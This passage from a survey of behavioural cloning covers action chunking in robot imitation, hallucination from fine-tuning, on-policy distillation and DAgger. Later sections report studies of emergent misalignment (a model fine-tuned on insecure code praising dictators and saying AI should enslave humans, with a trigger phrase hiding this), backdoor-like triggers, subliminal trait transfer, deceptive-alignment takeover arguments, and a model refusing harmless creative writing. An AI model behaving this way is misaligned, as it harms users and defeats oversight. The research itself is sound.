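If chunks compensate for the clone's missing memory, they should stop helping when the expert has no memory either. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. In their main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. The clones saw the latest two frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them.

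One expert was a program that chose its actions only from the current and previous states, so it used no information from further back than the clones could see. The second was a version of the program with human-like habits. It followed a hidden plan for where to move, waited up to 16 steps before starting the next phase, and sometimes repeated its alignment movements up to three times. The third expert was a person.

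Clones of the program without memory did best when they looked after every action. Clones of the person and of the program with added habits did best with chunks of intermediate length. A person differs from a program in many ways, but the two programs differed only in those habits, so comparing their clones gives strong evidence that the expert's memory affects how often a clone should look. In three other simulated tasks, Zeng and colleagues again found that chunks helped with human demonstrations but not with those of an expert without memory.

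The clones that looked often also acquired new habits. Some kept aligning the gripper with the table leg but never grasped it. A person might align the gripper two or three times before grasping the leg, but a clone with two frames of memory can't count its attempts, so each time it looks, it is as likely as before to align again. In a simulated kitchen, one clone reached towards a light switch, changed course for a nearby knob and collided with it. Carrying out a chunk of actions before looking again can take a clone past the point where it would repeat an alignment or switch targets.

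Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly, to see whether chunks would still be needed. They first varied the number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the memoryless program did best when it carried out four actions at a time. With 200 or more, it did best carrying out one at a time, and adding further demonstrations barely changed the best chunk length for the clone of either program.

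They next used a variant of DAgger, in which they let each clone act, marked where a failed attempt went wrong, and recorded the expert program completing the task from there. They did this three times, each time adding 40 of these corrections to the original 200 demonstrations. If compounding error were the main reason chunks help, the corrections should have helped most when the clone looked often.

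The best chunk length did not noticeably change for the program with habits and became slightly shorter for the memoryless program. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg, but not the endless alignment. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error matters less than the expert's memory once there is a moderate amount of data.

That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but they didn't try the corrections on any others. The corrections for the program with habits contained the same waits and repeated alignments, so they may have reinforced the problem while reducing drift.

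The results help to reconcile the findings of Zeng and colleagues with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose clones needed chunks even though their expert had no memory. Those clones learned from at most 100 runs, and Zeng and colleagues also found that clones needed chunks when trained on that few. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that, because Zhang and colleagues' expert completed only about 70% of attempts, keeping only the successes might have made its behaviour seem to depend on the past. This explanation is less convincing, because an expert that always takes the same action in a given situation takes it whether or not the attempt later succeeds.

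### Giving the clone a longer memory

A clone with enough memory should be able to imitate such an expert without chunks. Zeng and colleagues trained clones on 200 human demonstrations of the table task, with between 2 and 20 frames of history. The best clone with two frames carried out six actions at a time, while the best with 16 or 20 frames carried out one or two. When trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the program with habits, the best long-memory clone succeeded in 93.2% of attempts and the best two-frame clone in 90.6%.

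They also tested two tasks on a real two-armed robot: shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 attempts.

| Frames of history | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions per look | Paper, 4 actions | Paper, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
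| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Across the two tasks, clones that made a new observation after every two actions succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts with two frames of history and 35 of 40 with eight. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The best clones with a short history carried out eight actions at a time and succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts. The evidence that a longer history works better than carrying out several actions at once is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes frequent observation useful.

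This result is more favourable to history than those of de Haan and colleagues or Sobol Mark and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues used more demonstrations than many such experiments use. In several tasks, they also gave the network a separate pathway for recent frames and switched that pathway off 30% of the time during training, so that the network couldn't rely on those frames alone. But simpler networks also benefited from history in the other two simulated tasks, so this design doesn't fully explain the benefit.

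### An unlimited supply of demonstrations

All these experiments used a limited number of demonstrations, so it is hard to tell a shortage of data from a fault in cloning that more data wouldn't fix. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built OCBench to separate the two. It has 28 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as stacking blocks, opening drawers and moving disks between pegs, and uses programs as the experts.

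Programs used as experts in earlier tests often pushed at full strength or added random noise to every action, which people rarely do. Park and Levine wanted their programs to have three properties they attribute to human demonstrations: the movements follow narrow paths, each action depends on earlier ones, and people solve the same task in different ways. Each program picks random points for the arm to pass through and joins them with a smooth curve. It varies its grip, speed, route and strategy, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers.

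The simulator can produce up to 200,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so a clone can train on a continuous stream of new demonstrations instead of reusing the same ones.

Even with this supply, clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely at placing a single block and at moving a single disk. Clones that carried out 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did far better. The gap was much smaller in two earlier sets of tasks with machine-generated demonstrations. More data couldn't make the memoryless clones succeed because they cannot represent an expert that follows a hidden plan. Spencer and colleagues had identified this inability as a condition under which cloning can keep failing.

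Park and Levine tested whether the clones failed because choosing an action at every step gives errors more chances to accumulate. They trained a clone that also chose an action at every step, but from an observation delayed by a random zero to nine steps. It did well, though not as well as chunking, so frequent decisions can't be the whole explanation. OCBench runs at 50 steps per second, and Lazzati and colleagues also found that delays alone fell short at that rate.

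They then removed the time dependence from the demonstrations by having the program make a new random plan at every step, so its next action no longer depended on an earlier plan. This reduced the gap between single actions and chunks but did not close it. Park and Levine conclude that both the expert's memory and compounding error may contribute, but they do not determine how much each does.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, chunks gave no benefit when the expert was memoryless. One possible reason is that their program for the table task always acted the same way in the same situation, whereas a program that draws a new plan at every step is highly random. A clone of it that looks at every step might keep switching between plans. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

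### A longer history still did harm

Park and Levine also gave clones the last 25 states as input. These clones predicted the expert's actions more accurately than clones given only the current state, yet they could do worse at the task. The clones were trained on the stream of new demonstrations, so overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples, can't be the cause.

Park and Levine leave two explanations open. The clone may be copying its previous action, a form of causal confusion, or the larger input may be more likely to contain something unfamiliar.

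The conflict with Zeng and colleagues' results on memory is also unresolved. At 50 steps per second, 25 states cover only half a second, and neighbouring states are nearly identical. That might make it especially easy for a clone to work out its last action and repeat it.

### When overfitting helps

On two OCBench tasks with fixed sets of 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations, the clones' success rate generally held steady or improved while the validation loss, the error on held-out examples, rose. In ordinary supervised learning, people often stop training when this loss starts to rise, because the network has begun to memorise. On these tasks, the clones succeeded substantially less often at the point of lowest validation loss than at the end of training.

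More data could even hurt performance. Clones trained on 10,000 demonstrations did better than those trained on 50,000 in one task, and better than those trained on 30,000 in another. The differences were small but statistically significant, and Park and Levine repeated the comparison with four independently generated sets of each size.

Codevilla and colleagues had found that training on more hours of driving made the policy succeed less often, and attributed this to a lack of variety in the recordings. In OCBench, the small and large datasets came from the same programs with the same settings, so a difference in the kind of data can't explain the result.

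Park and Levine consider three other explanations. One is that the loss used to train these policies, which measures how well the network removes noise from an action, predicts performance poorly. The squared distance between the clone's finished actions and the expert's predicted it better. But that distance levelled off after 200,000 training steps while success kept rising, and it didn't fully explain why smaller sets could perform better. They conclude that the choice of loss can't be the full explanation.

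Another possible explanation is that the network was too small to learn from the larger set. But networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, still performed better with the smaller sets, so limited size can't be the only cause.

They leave open the possibility that a clone that has memorised its demonstrations follows one of them closely. Suppose two recorded drivers take slightly different lines through a bend. A clone that blends them may drive a line that neither took, while a clone that sticks to one stays in situations the recordings cover. This could reduce drift even if the clone's predictions for new demonstrations got worse. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this explanation.

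Network size did affect performance, which kept improving up to about half a billion parameters, even though the clones received exact positions instead of images. Networks trained on older machine-generated demonstrations are typically about a thousandth of that size. Park and Levine tested whether the type of policy explained the need for large networks by replacing it with one that predicts a series of discrete codes for each chunk. Smaller networks did better than before, but success still rose with size, so the type of policy isn't the only reason. They leave open the possibility that human-like behaviour is hard to fit.

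### The same information on a different scale

Park and Levine's last experiment changed only the units of the inputs. In one version they chose the scale of each input by hand, and in another they gave every input the same range. In two more, they then multiplied the inputs for spatial position by 0.1 or by 10. All four versions contained the same information, and all the clones trained on an unlimited stream of demonstrations.

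The clones had almost the same training and validation errors, but their success rates differed substantially. The scale of an input can affect whether a network learns to use it. In the linear example that explains DoPr, multiplying an input by 10 makes gradient descent learn its effect 100 times faster. Two clones might therefore rely on different inputs, so that they act alike where the expert went but differently in unfamiliar positions.

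Park and Levine are fairly confident in this kind of explanation. To test it, they let the clones act, asked the scripted expert for a new plan in each situation the clones reached, and compared its actions with theirs. By this measure, clones with different scales had clearly different errors, and those errors corresponded better to success than the validation errors did. The measure is imperfect because it counts a valid action as wrong if the expert chose another.

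Most of these experiments used only two random seeds per setting, and the experts were human-like programs, not people. Preliminary tests with camera images gave similar results for chunking and overfitting. In one of these tests, validation error and error in the situations the clones reached gave opposite rankings of clones trained on images and clones trained on exact positions. The second ranking matched their success rates better, but measuring the second error requires an expert that can supply an action in any situation, which a set of recordings can't do.

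## What do language models pick up from demonstrations that the demonstrators did not show?

Language models learn largely by behavioural cloning. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the token the human writer used, using the same maximum likelihood objective as for any clone with discrete actions.

Developers usually train language models by imitation in two stages. Pre-training on an enormous collection of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Supervised fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant, using a much smaller set of questions and instructions with example answers. In both stages the model learns to predict each token from earlier text that someone else wrote, but in use its input also includes the tokens it has already generated, so a wrong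 word becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

Language models avoid several of the difficulties that robots face. Tokens are discrete, the model can use a long stretch of earlier text as memory, and a token's only immediate effect is to extend the text. But the model still can't observe what the writer knew.

### The confident form of an answer

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that the gap between what the writer knows and what the model knows teaches the model to make things up. A writer with more common sense than the model needs to ask fewer questions. The model learns to ask as rarely as the writer did, so it often lacks information the writer had. The mixture formula for hidden variables implies that imitating the writer then amounts to guessing the missing information and acting as confidently as if the model had observed it.

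Gao adds that the fault is hard to notice, because nothing in the output marks which parts were guesses. The opposite can also happen, where a model that knows more than its demonstrators asks for information it doesn't need. Differences in ability can cause errors too. A model that is worse than its demonstrators at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as rarely as they did, and get more sums wrong.

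The Decoder reports that in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described two kinds of hallucination, the usual name for an invented answer. In one of them, the model completes a pattern without expressing uncertainty.

Two facts are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that one fine-tuning question asks where Marie Curie was born, with the example answer Warsaw, and another asks where a minor Victorian botanist was born, with the example answer Leeds. The writer looked both up. The base model gives Warsaw a probability of 95% but Leeds only 2%, with the rest spread over other towns. Let c be the probability that the model names a town at all instead of answering "I don't know". The loss on the two examples is

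−log(0.95c) − log(0.02c)

This is lowest when c is 1, so training teaches the model to name a town in both cases, although it has learned the answer in only one. If someone then asks about another obscure botanist, the model gives its best guess in the same form as Warsaw, even if that guess has only a 10% chance of being right. Once the town is in its output, the model may go on to describe a childhood there, which is self-delusion again.

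Now suppose the example answer for the botanist is "I don't know", and the model can use a different value of c for each question. The loss becomes

−log(0.95c₁) − log(1 − c₂)

which is lowest when the model always names a town for Curie and never does for the botanist. This works only if something inside the network distinguishes the facts it knows from the ones it doesn't. If nothing does, the two values have to be equal, the best choice is one half, and the model refuses half the questions about Marie Curie. Whoever writes the examples also needs to find out what the model knows, since their own knowledge is no guide.

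The model can also lower its loss by learning that the botanist came from Leeds, and learning this has its own side effects.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

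The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. If it continued for 50 passes, they did a lot. A straight line fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Once the model has learned the whole training set, the formula gives 44.2% if all the facts were known and 36.4% if half were unknown. The harm also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training set.

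Gekhman and colleagues see this as evidence that the model learns to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. But one of their results doesn't fit that explanation very well. They trained a model only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions that the base model had reliably got right. It answered 95.6% of them correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A habit of answering confidently shouldn't lower accuracy on those questions, because the confident answer was the correct one.

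In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer Qwen and Llama models and found the same pattern. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left the unknown facts out of the training set.

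In one experiment, researchers taught a language model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely, and training on either kind rewarded it equally for answering questions it had no basis for. A million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random codes never lowered it by more than 4. If the loss came from learning to answer without a basis, both kinds should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

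Between these extremes, the damage followed the resemblance. With 10,000 new places, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two mixtures of name and code, and 10.3 points for city-like names. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. One training step that teaches answer a for a new subject changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

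η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece too, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are alike. A code's vector has much less in common with Milan's.

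In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how learning new facts affects a model's accuracy, using invented people with four attributes each. When every training example about one attribute, such as the university a person attended, was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it already knew about. A small number of new facts did much less harm if the training set still included known facts about the same attribute. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it answered, and the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. This is close to causal confusion, because the model relies more on the form of the question than on the part that determines the answer.

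Much of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured looks like interference between memories, which isn't specific to imitation. But Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model used to answer correctly, while the argument from cloning is mainly about questions that it could never answer correctly.

### Refusals that do not carry over

Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a model was asked an unfamiliar question, its answer tended to resemble those in its unfamiliar training examples. If the answers in those examples were "I don't know", the model also answered "I don't know".

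Gekhman and colleagues had tried the same relabelling on a set in which half the examples were unknown to the model. The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. But its correct answers fell to about 36% of all questions, so it had also stopped answering some that it would have got right.

In the most direct recent test, which uses long answers, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026, *Stick to What You Know*) split each answer in 3,468 crowd-written conversations into separate claims. For every claim that needed knowledge, they asked the base model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, five differently worded questions and sampled two replies to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one. Another language model then rewrote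 the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left.

To isolate the effect of unknown claims, the researchers trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in the mix of known and unknown claims in their training answers. The researchers tested each version on descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects, and on biographies of another 500 people.

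| Known share of the claims that need knowledge | Supported claims, descriptions | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The last column is the best evidence for the argument from cloning. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within the base model's knowledge learned to refuse often. This makes sense if the model learns a rule for when to refuse, because answers containing claims the base model doesn't know contradict any rule based on what it knows. The comparison isn't perfect, because the answers in the 0% version were shorter, and Becker and colleagues ran it on only one base model and one set of conversations.

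Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the full rewriting method raised the share of claims in biographies that were supported from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The model also picked up an unintended habit of refusing harmless requests. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where a lack of knowledge was no reason to refuse.

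Training the model on its own answers doesn't solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues tested an earlier method that does this, based on the assumption that a model's own text contains only what it knows. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the base model's answers already contained made-up claims. This fits *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which found that confident errors appeared as soon as a model began to acquire facts, before any fine-tuning. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training also encourages guessing, because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

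### A teacher that scores the student's own text

In all these experiments, the model trained on fixed answers. In on-policy distillation, a student model trains on answers it has written itself, with another language model, the teacher, as the expert. At each token of an answer, the teacher provides its own probabilities for the next token, and the student moves its probabilities towards them. As in DAgger, the learner gets expert feedback on situations it reached itself. Human experts find this feedback tiring to give, but a teacher model can provide it for any text.

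A common version of the loss adds up, over the tokens of the student's answer,

KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

Reverse KL divergence is high when the student favours a token that the teacher would hardly ever use. Forward KL divergence is high when the student neglects a token that the teacher uses, so minimising it can push a small student to spread its probability too widely.

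On-policy distillation often works better than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. This is hard to reconcile with Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee, under which learning from recorded demonstrations should work as well as learning from an expert who can be consulted. In some cases the student may be too small to represent the teacher's policy, but the advantage also appears when the two share the same architecture.

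In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues propose that the teacher is noisy. Let π* be the clean expert that the student should match. The teacher follows it most of the time and otherwise follows some other policy ν:

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

where η is the noise level. Their first results assume that the learner knows both η and ν, and that π* is one of the candidate policies. Even then, the number of recordings needed to get within ε of the clean expert can grow as

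log|Π| / (ε (1 − η)^(H+2))

where |Π| is the number of candidates and H is the number of tokens. With noise on 1% of tokens, the extra factor is about 2.8 for a 100-token answer and about 24,000 for a 1,000-token one. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

If the teacher makes a mistake at line 3 of a long calculation, the rest of the demonstration continues from a wrong number and may not show how to continue a correct calculation. If each token independently has probability η of introducing an error, the chance that a demonstration is still error-free after H tokens is (1 − η)^H, so error-free examples of late steps are very rare.

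A student that asks for advice on its own text avoids this problem. If its first 500 tokens are right, the teacher's advice on the next one is clean with probability 1 − η, no matter how often the teacher would have made mistakes writing those 500 itself. If the clean expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the exponential factor shrinks to about 1/(1 − η)², which doesn't depend on length. For other experts, the guarantee that Sriraman and colleagues give for their algorithm requires a number of runs that grows as H², where H is the length.

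They also drop the assumption that the learner knows the noise, for experts that always make the same choice. Suppose that η is at most α and that ν never gives any single token a probability above ρ. The number of runs needed is then of order

log|Π| / (ε (1 − α(1 + ρ))²)

provided that α(1 + ρ) is below 1. The teacher gives the right token a probability of at least 1 − α and any wrong one at most αρ, so this condition keeps the right token in the lead. With α at 0.4 and ρ at 0.1, the right token has at least 60% and each wrong one at most 4%. As with the majority vote among chess players, the guarantee doesn't hold if the teacher usually makes the same wrong choice.

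The experiments support part of this theory. In one, Sriraman and colleagues trained small networks to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out each step. Ordinary cloning learned fastest when the teacher made no errors. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of error at each token and made everything after its first error random. Their own version of on-policy distillation, in which the student always writes its most likely token, still reached perfect accuracy, while cloning learned nothing from over a million examples.

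Standard on-policy distillation, which samples the student's tokens at random, learned nothing either. It failed again on school mathematics problems when the researchers made the teacher so random that it got every answer wrong, but one version of their own method still made some progress. The theory therefore supports consulting the teacher, but these tests don't show that noise explains why the standard method does well in practice. With the normal teacher, every on-policy method beat cloning on the mathematics problems, possibly because the student was about a quarter of the teacher's size and had limited capacity.

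*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports that students trained only on runs containing noisy signals from the teacher improved about as fast as students trained on all runs. If the content of the teacher's signals matters so little, some of the improvement may come from something other than matching the teacher.

On-policy distillation does not remove the gap between what the teacher and the student have learned. If the teacher model has learned where a botanist was born and the student has not, the teacher will still favour a confident answer, and the student will still have to guess the town.

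### Bad examples with wide effects

Narrow demonstrations can also change how an assistant behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security hole the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some praised dictators, and others said that AI should enslave humans.

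In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it to teach a security class. The code alone therefore can't be the cause. The two insecure-code datasets differ in what the code implies about an assistant that provides it. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model's misaligned answers then also depended on that phrase, so ordinary tests without it would have found almost no misalignment.

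The mixture formula offers one way to understand this, if the hidden variable u stands for the kind of writer. A base model has learned from many kinds of writer, and it can fit the insecure code either by learning a narrow rule about code or by giving more weight to writers who harm the people they are meant to help. The second change also affects what the model writes about dictators. This is an interpretation, but later work is consistent with it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a pattern of activity linked to villainous characters grew stronger in such models, and that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

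In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In the original experiment, which used code, the effect was weaker in open models than in GPT-4o, and most of GPT-4o's answers were still normal.

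Unlike a competent expert's demonstrations, these were bad. The model imitated them when writing code, but it also generalised from them surprisingly far.

### Traits that the data do not show

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can pick up another model's preference from data that doesn't mention it. The researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls had no such effect.

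Students also picked up harmful traits. In one experiment, the teacher had been trained on insecure code, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

Two results count against the idea that the numbers contain a hidden code that any reader could learn. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt, without training, did not give it the trait, and the trait generally failed to pass between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher share starting weights, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data are about.

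The core of the proof is short. Suppose student and teacher both start from weights θ, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. On any given input their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how the outputs respond to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

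Δᵀ JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, never away, even if the inputs are lists of numbers and Δ is about owls. With different starting weights, J differs between the two networks and the argument no longer holds.

The result covers only one small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full training. In practice the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it largely to a small share of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

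Here the teacher has the trait but its demonstrations don't visibly show it, so reading them can't reveal the problem. The mechanism depends on shared starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect the same transfer from human demonstrators. The transfer matters more for distillation, where the teacher and student often come from the same base model.

### Would a very good imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in AI Magazine, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program trained only to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of anyone, so the better a program imitates humans, the less likely it is to cause extinction.

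Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that predicting people well may require a goal-seeking process inside the network, if only to choose what to compute next, and that such a process might seize power to achieve its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of, and that a model of the world in which those choices also affect events on Earth is more complicated and explains the past no better. They add that a network that works out a plan in order to predict a planner hasn't carried out the plan.

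David Krueger suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" may be a simpler description of human demonstrations than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make certain of X, so a good learner would easily distinguish the two. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own text as a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can write that a character conquers the world without being able to write a plan that would work.

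The most abstract argument is Paul Christiano's. A predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another universe are generating its data, and those beings could insert well-timed errors to serve their own ends. Christiano claims only that this argument may be right. Cohen and Hutter think a simpler hypothesis would always get more weight, because whatever process the beings use to pick a world to imitate could explain the data without them. Cohen published a response to Christiano in 2021, and the two debated it in the comments.

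The last argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, is that a process inside the network might imitate people faithfully during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter object that during training such a process would only let the rest of the network imitate. Training would tend to replace it with a constant signal to imitate and use the freed capacity for better predictions. They admit that this objection isn't conclusive, particularly for networks that use the same weights for several purposes.

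Their central argument assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well, but clones that predict recorded behaviour accurately don't always imitate well in rollouts. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a clone that drifts off course usually becomes incompetent, and a takeover would require sustained competence in situations that no human has been in.

Emergent misalignment is a bigger problem for their reply to Branwen. They consider it unlikely that a model would cast itself as a dangerous AI unless someone arranged it, yet training on 6,000 examples of bad code moved GPT-4o some way in that direction without any story casting it in that role. They are still right that a model imitating a malicious person would be limited to what that person could do, but this compares the model with only one person at a time. Thousands of fast copies working together might achieve things that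 no individual has, so the fact that no human has ever taken over is little evidence about what they could do.

The conclusion also applies only to imitation. Cohen and Hutter regard systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods as a real danger, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. Few current assistants are trained by imitation alone. OLMo 3, one of the models that Becker and colleagues used, is trained by supervised fine-tuning, then on preferences between answers, then by reinforcement learning.

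## Which remedies work, and what do they require?

Developers can supplement demonstrations with, for example, expert advice about the policy's own mistakes, disturbances that force corrections, or practice in which the policy's performance is scored. An addition can remove a fault only if it supplies information that the demonstrations lack, so the right remedy depends on the fault's cause.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it requires |
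|---|---|---|
| Expert labels in situations the clone reached | Drift, and cues that mislead the clone when it acts | An expert on call, and runs by an unfinished clone |
| Noise while the expert acts | Drift close to the expert's path | New demonstrations by an expert who can correct for the noise |
| Artificial disturbances in old recordings | Drift in the robot's own position | A way to work out the right correction |
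| Practice scored by resemblance to the expert | Drift and freezing | Many runs, on a robot or in a simulator |
| Practice scored by a reward | Any fault that lowers the reward | Many runs, and a reward that measures what the trainers want |
| Extra sensors, or an expert who knows less | Unobserved feedback | New demonstrations |
| Cutting still frames | Copied pauses | Pauses that serve no purpose |
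| Recording where the expert looked | Reliance on the wrong cue | An eye tracker |

### Asking the expert about the clone's own situations

A clone that drifts onto the verge needs to know what the expert would do there, and the most direct way to find out is to ask. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, turns this into a routine:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first clone trains on the recordings.
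2. The clone performs the task. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the clone's on a random share β of the steps, and β shrinks from round to round.
3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. A new clone trains on these labels together with all the earlier data.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the trainers keep the clone that does best in a validation test.

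DAgger aims to shrink ε′, the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, because the loss is at most uTε′, where u is again the most that one mistake can cost once the expert takes over. In each round, the clone acts before the expert has labelled the situations it is about to reach, so its errors there are a fair test. With a suitable learning method, the average of these errors over many rounds approaches ε_N, the error of the single best policy for all the situations collected. At least one clone in the series must do as well as the average, so after enough rounds one of them satisfies

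J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ uTε_N + a constant

With 100 steps, an ε_N of 0.001 and a u of 5, the first term is 0.5, compared with 10 in the quadratic bound for ordinary cloning.

This guarantee helps only if the expert can recover from the clone's mistakes. Otherwise, u is as large as T and nothing improves. Some policy the clone could learn must also agree with the expert in nearly all the situations collected. The proof assumes a training loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have. It also requires on the order of uT rounds, or u²T² if each round contains only a few runs. In the example, that would be 500 or 250,000 rounds. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, describes the same improvement from quadratic to linear growth as DAgger's main attraction.

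In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Ordinary clones fell off about as often no matter how many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical. The clone trained with DAgger no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary clone often got stuck pressed against an obstacle. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so no demonstration showed how to get out of that position. With DAgger, the expert labelled the positions the clones reached, including this one, and they learned to jump free. They did slightly better when the expert kept some control in the early rounds (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, in stages about 4,250 long). Ross and colleagues suggest that this avoided filling the data with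 near-identical views of Mario stuck in one place.

The labels still come from the same expert, so they contain the same habits. A driver who always holds the wheel 1 degree too far left will also do so on the verge. This may be why the corrections Zeng and colleagues collected did not stop the endless alignment.

### Letting a person take over

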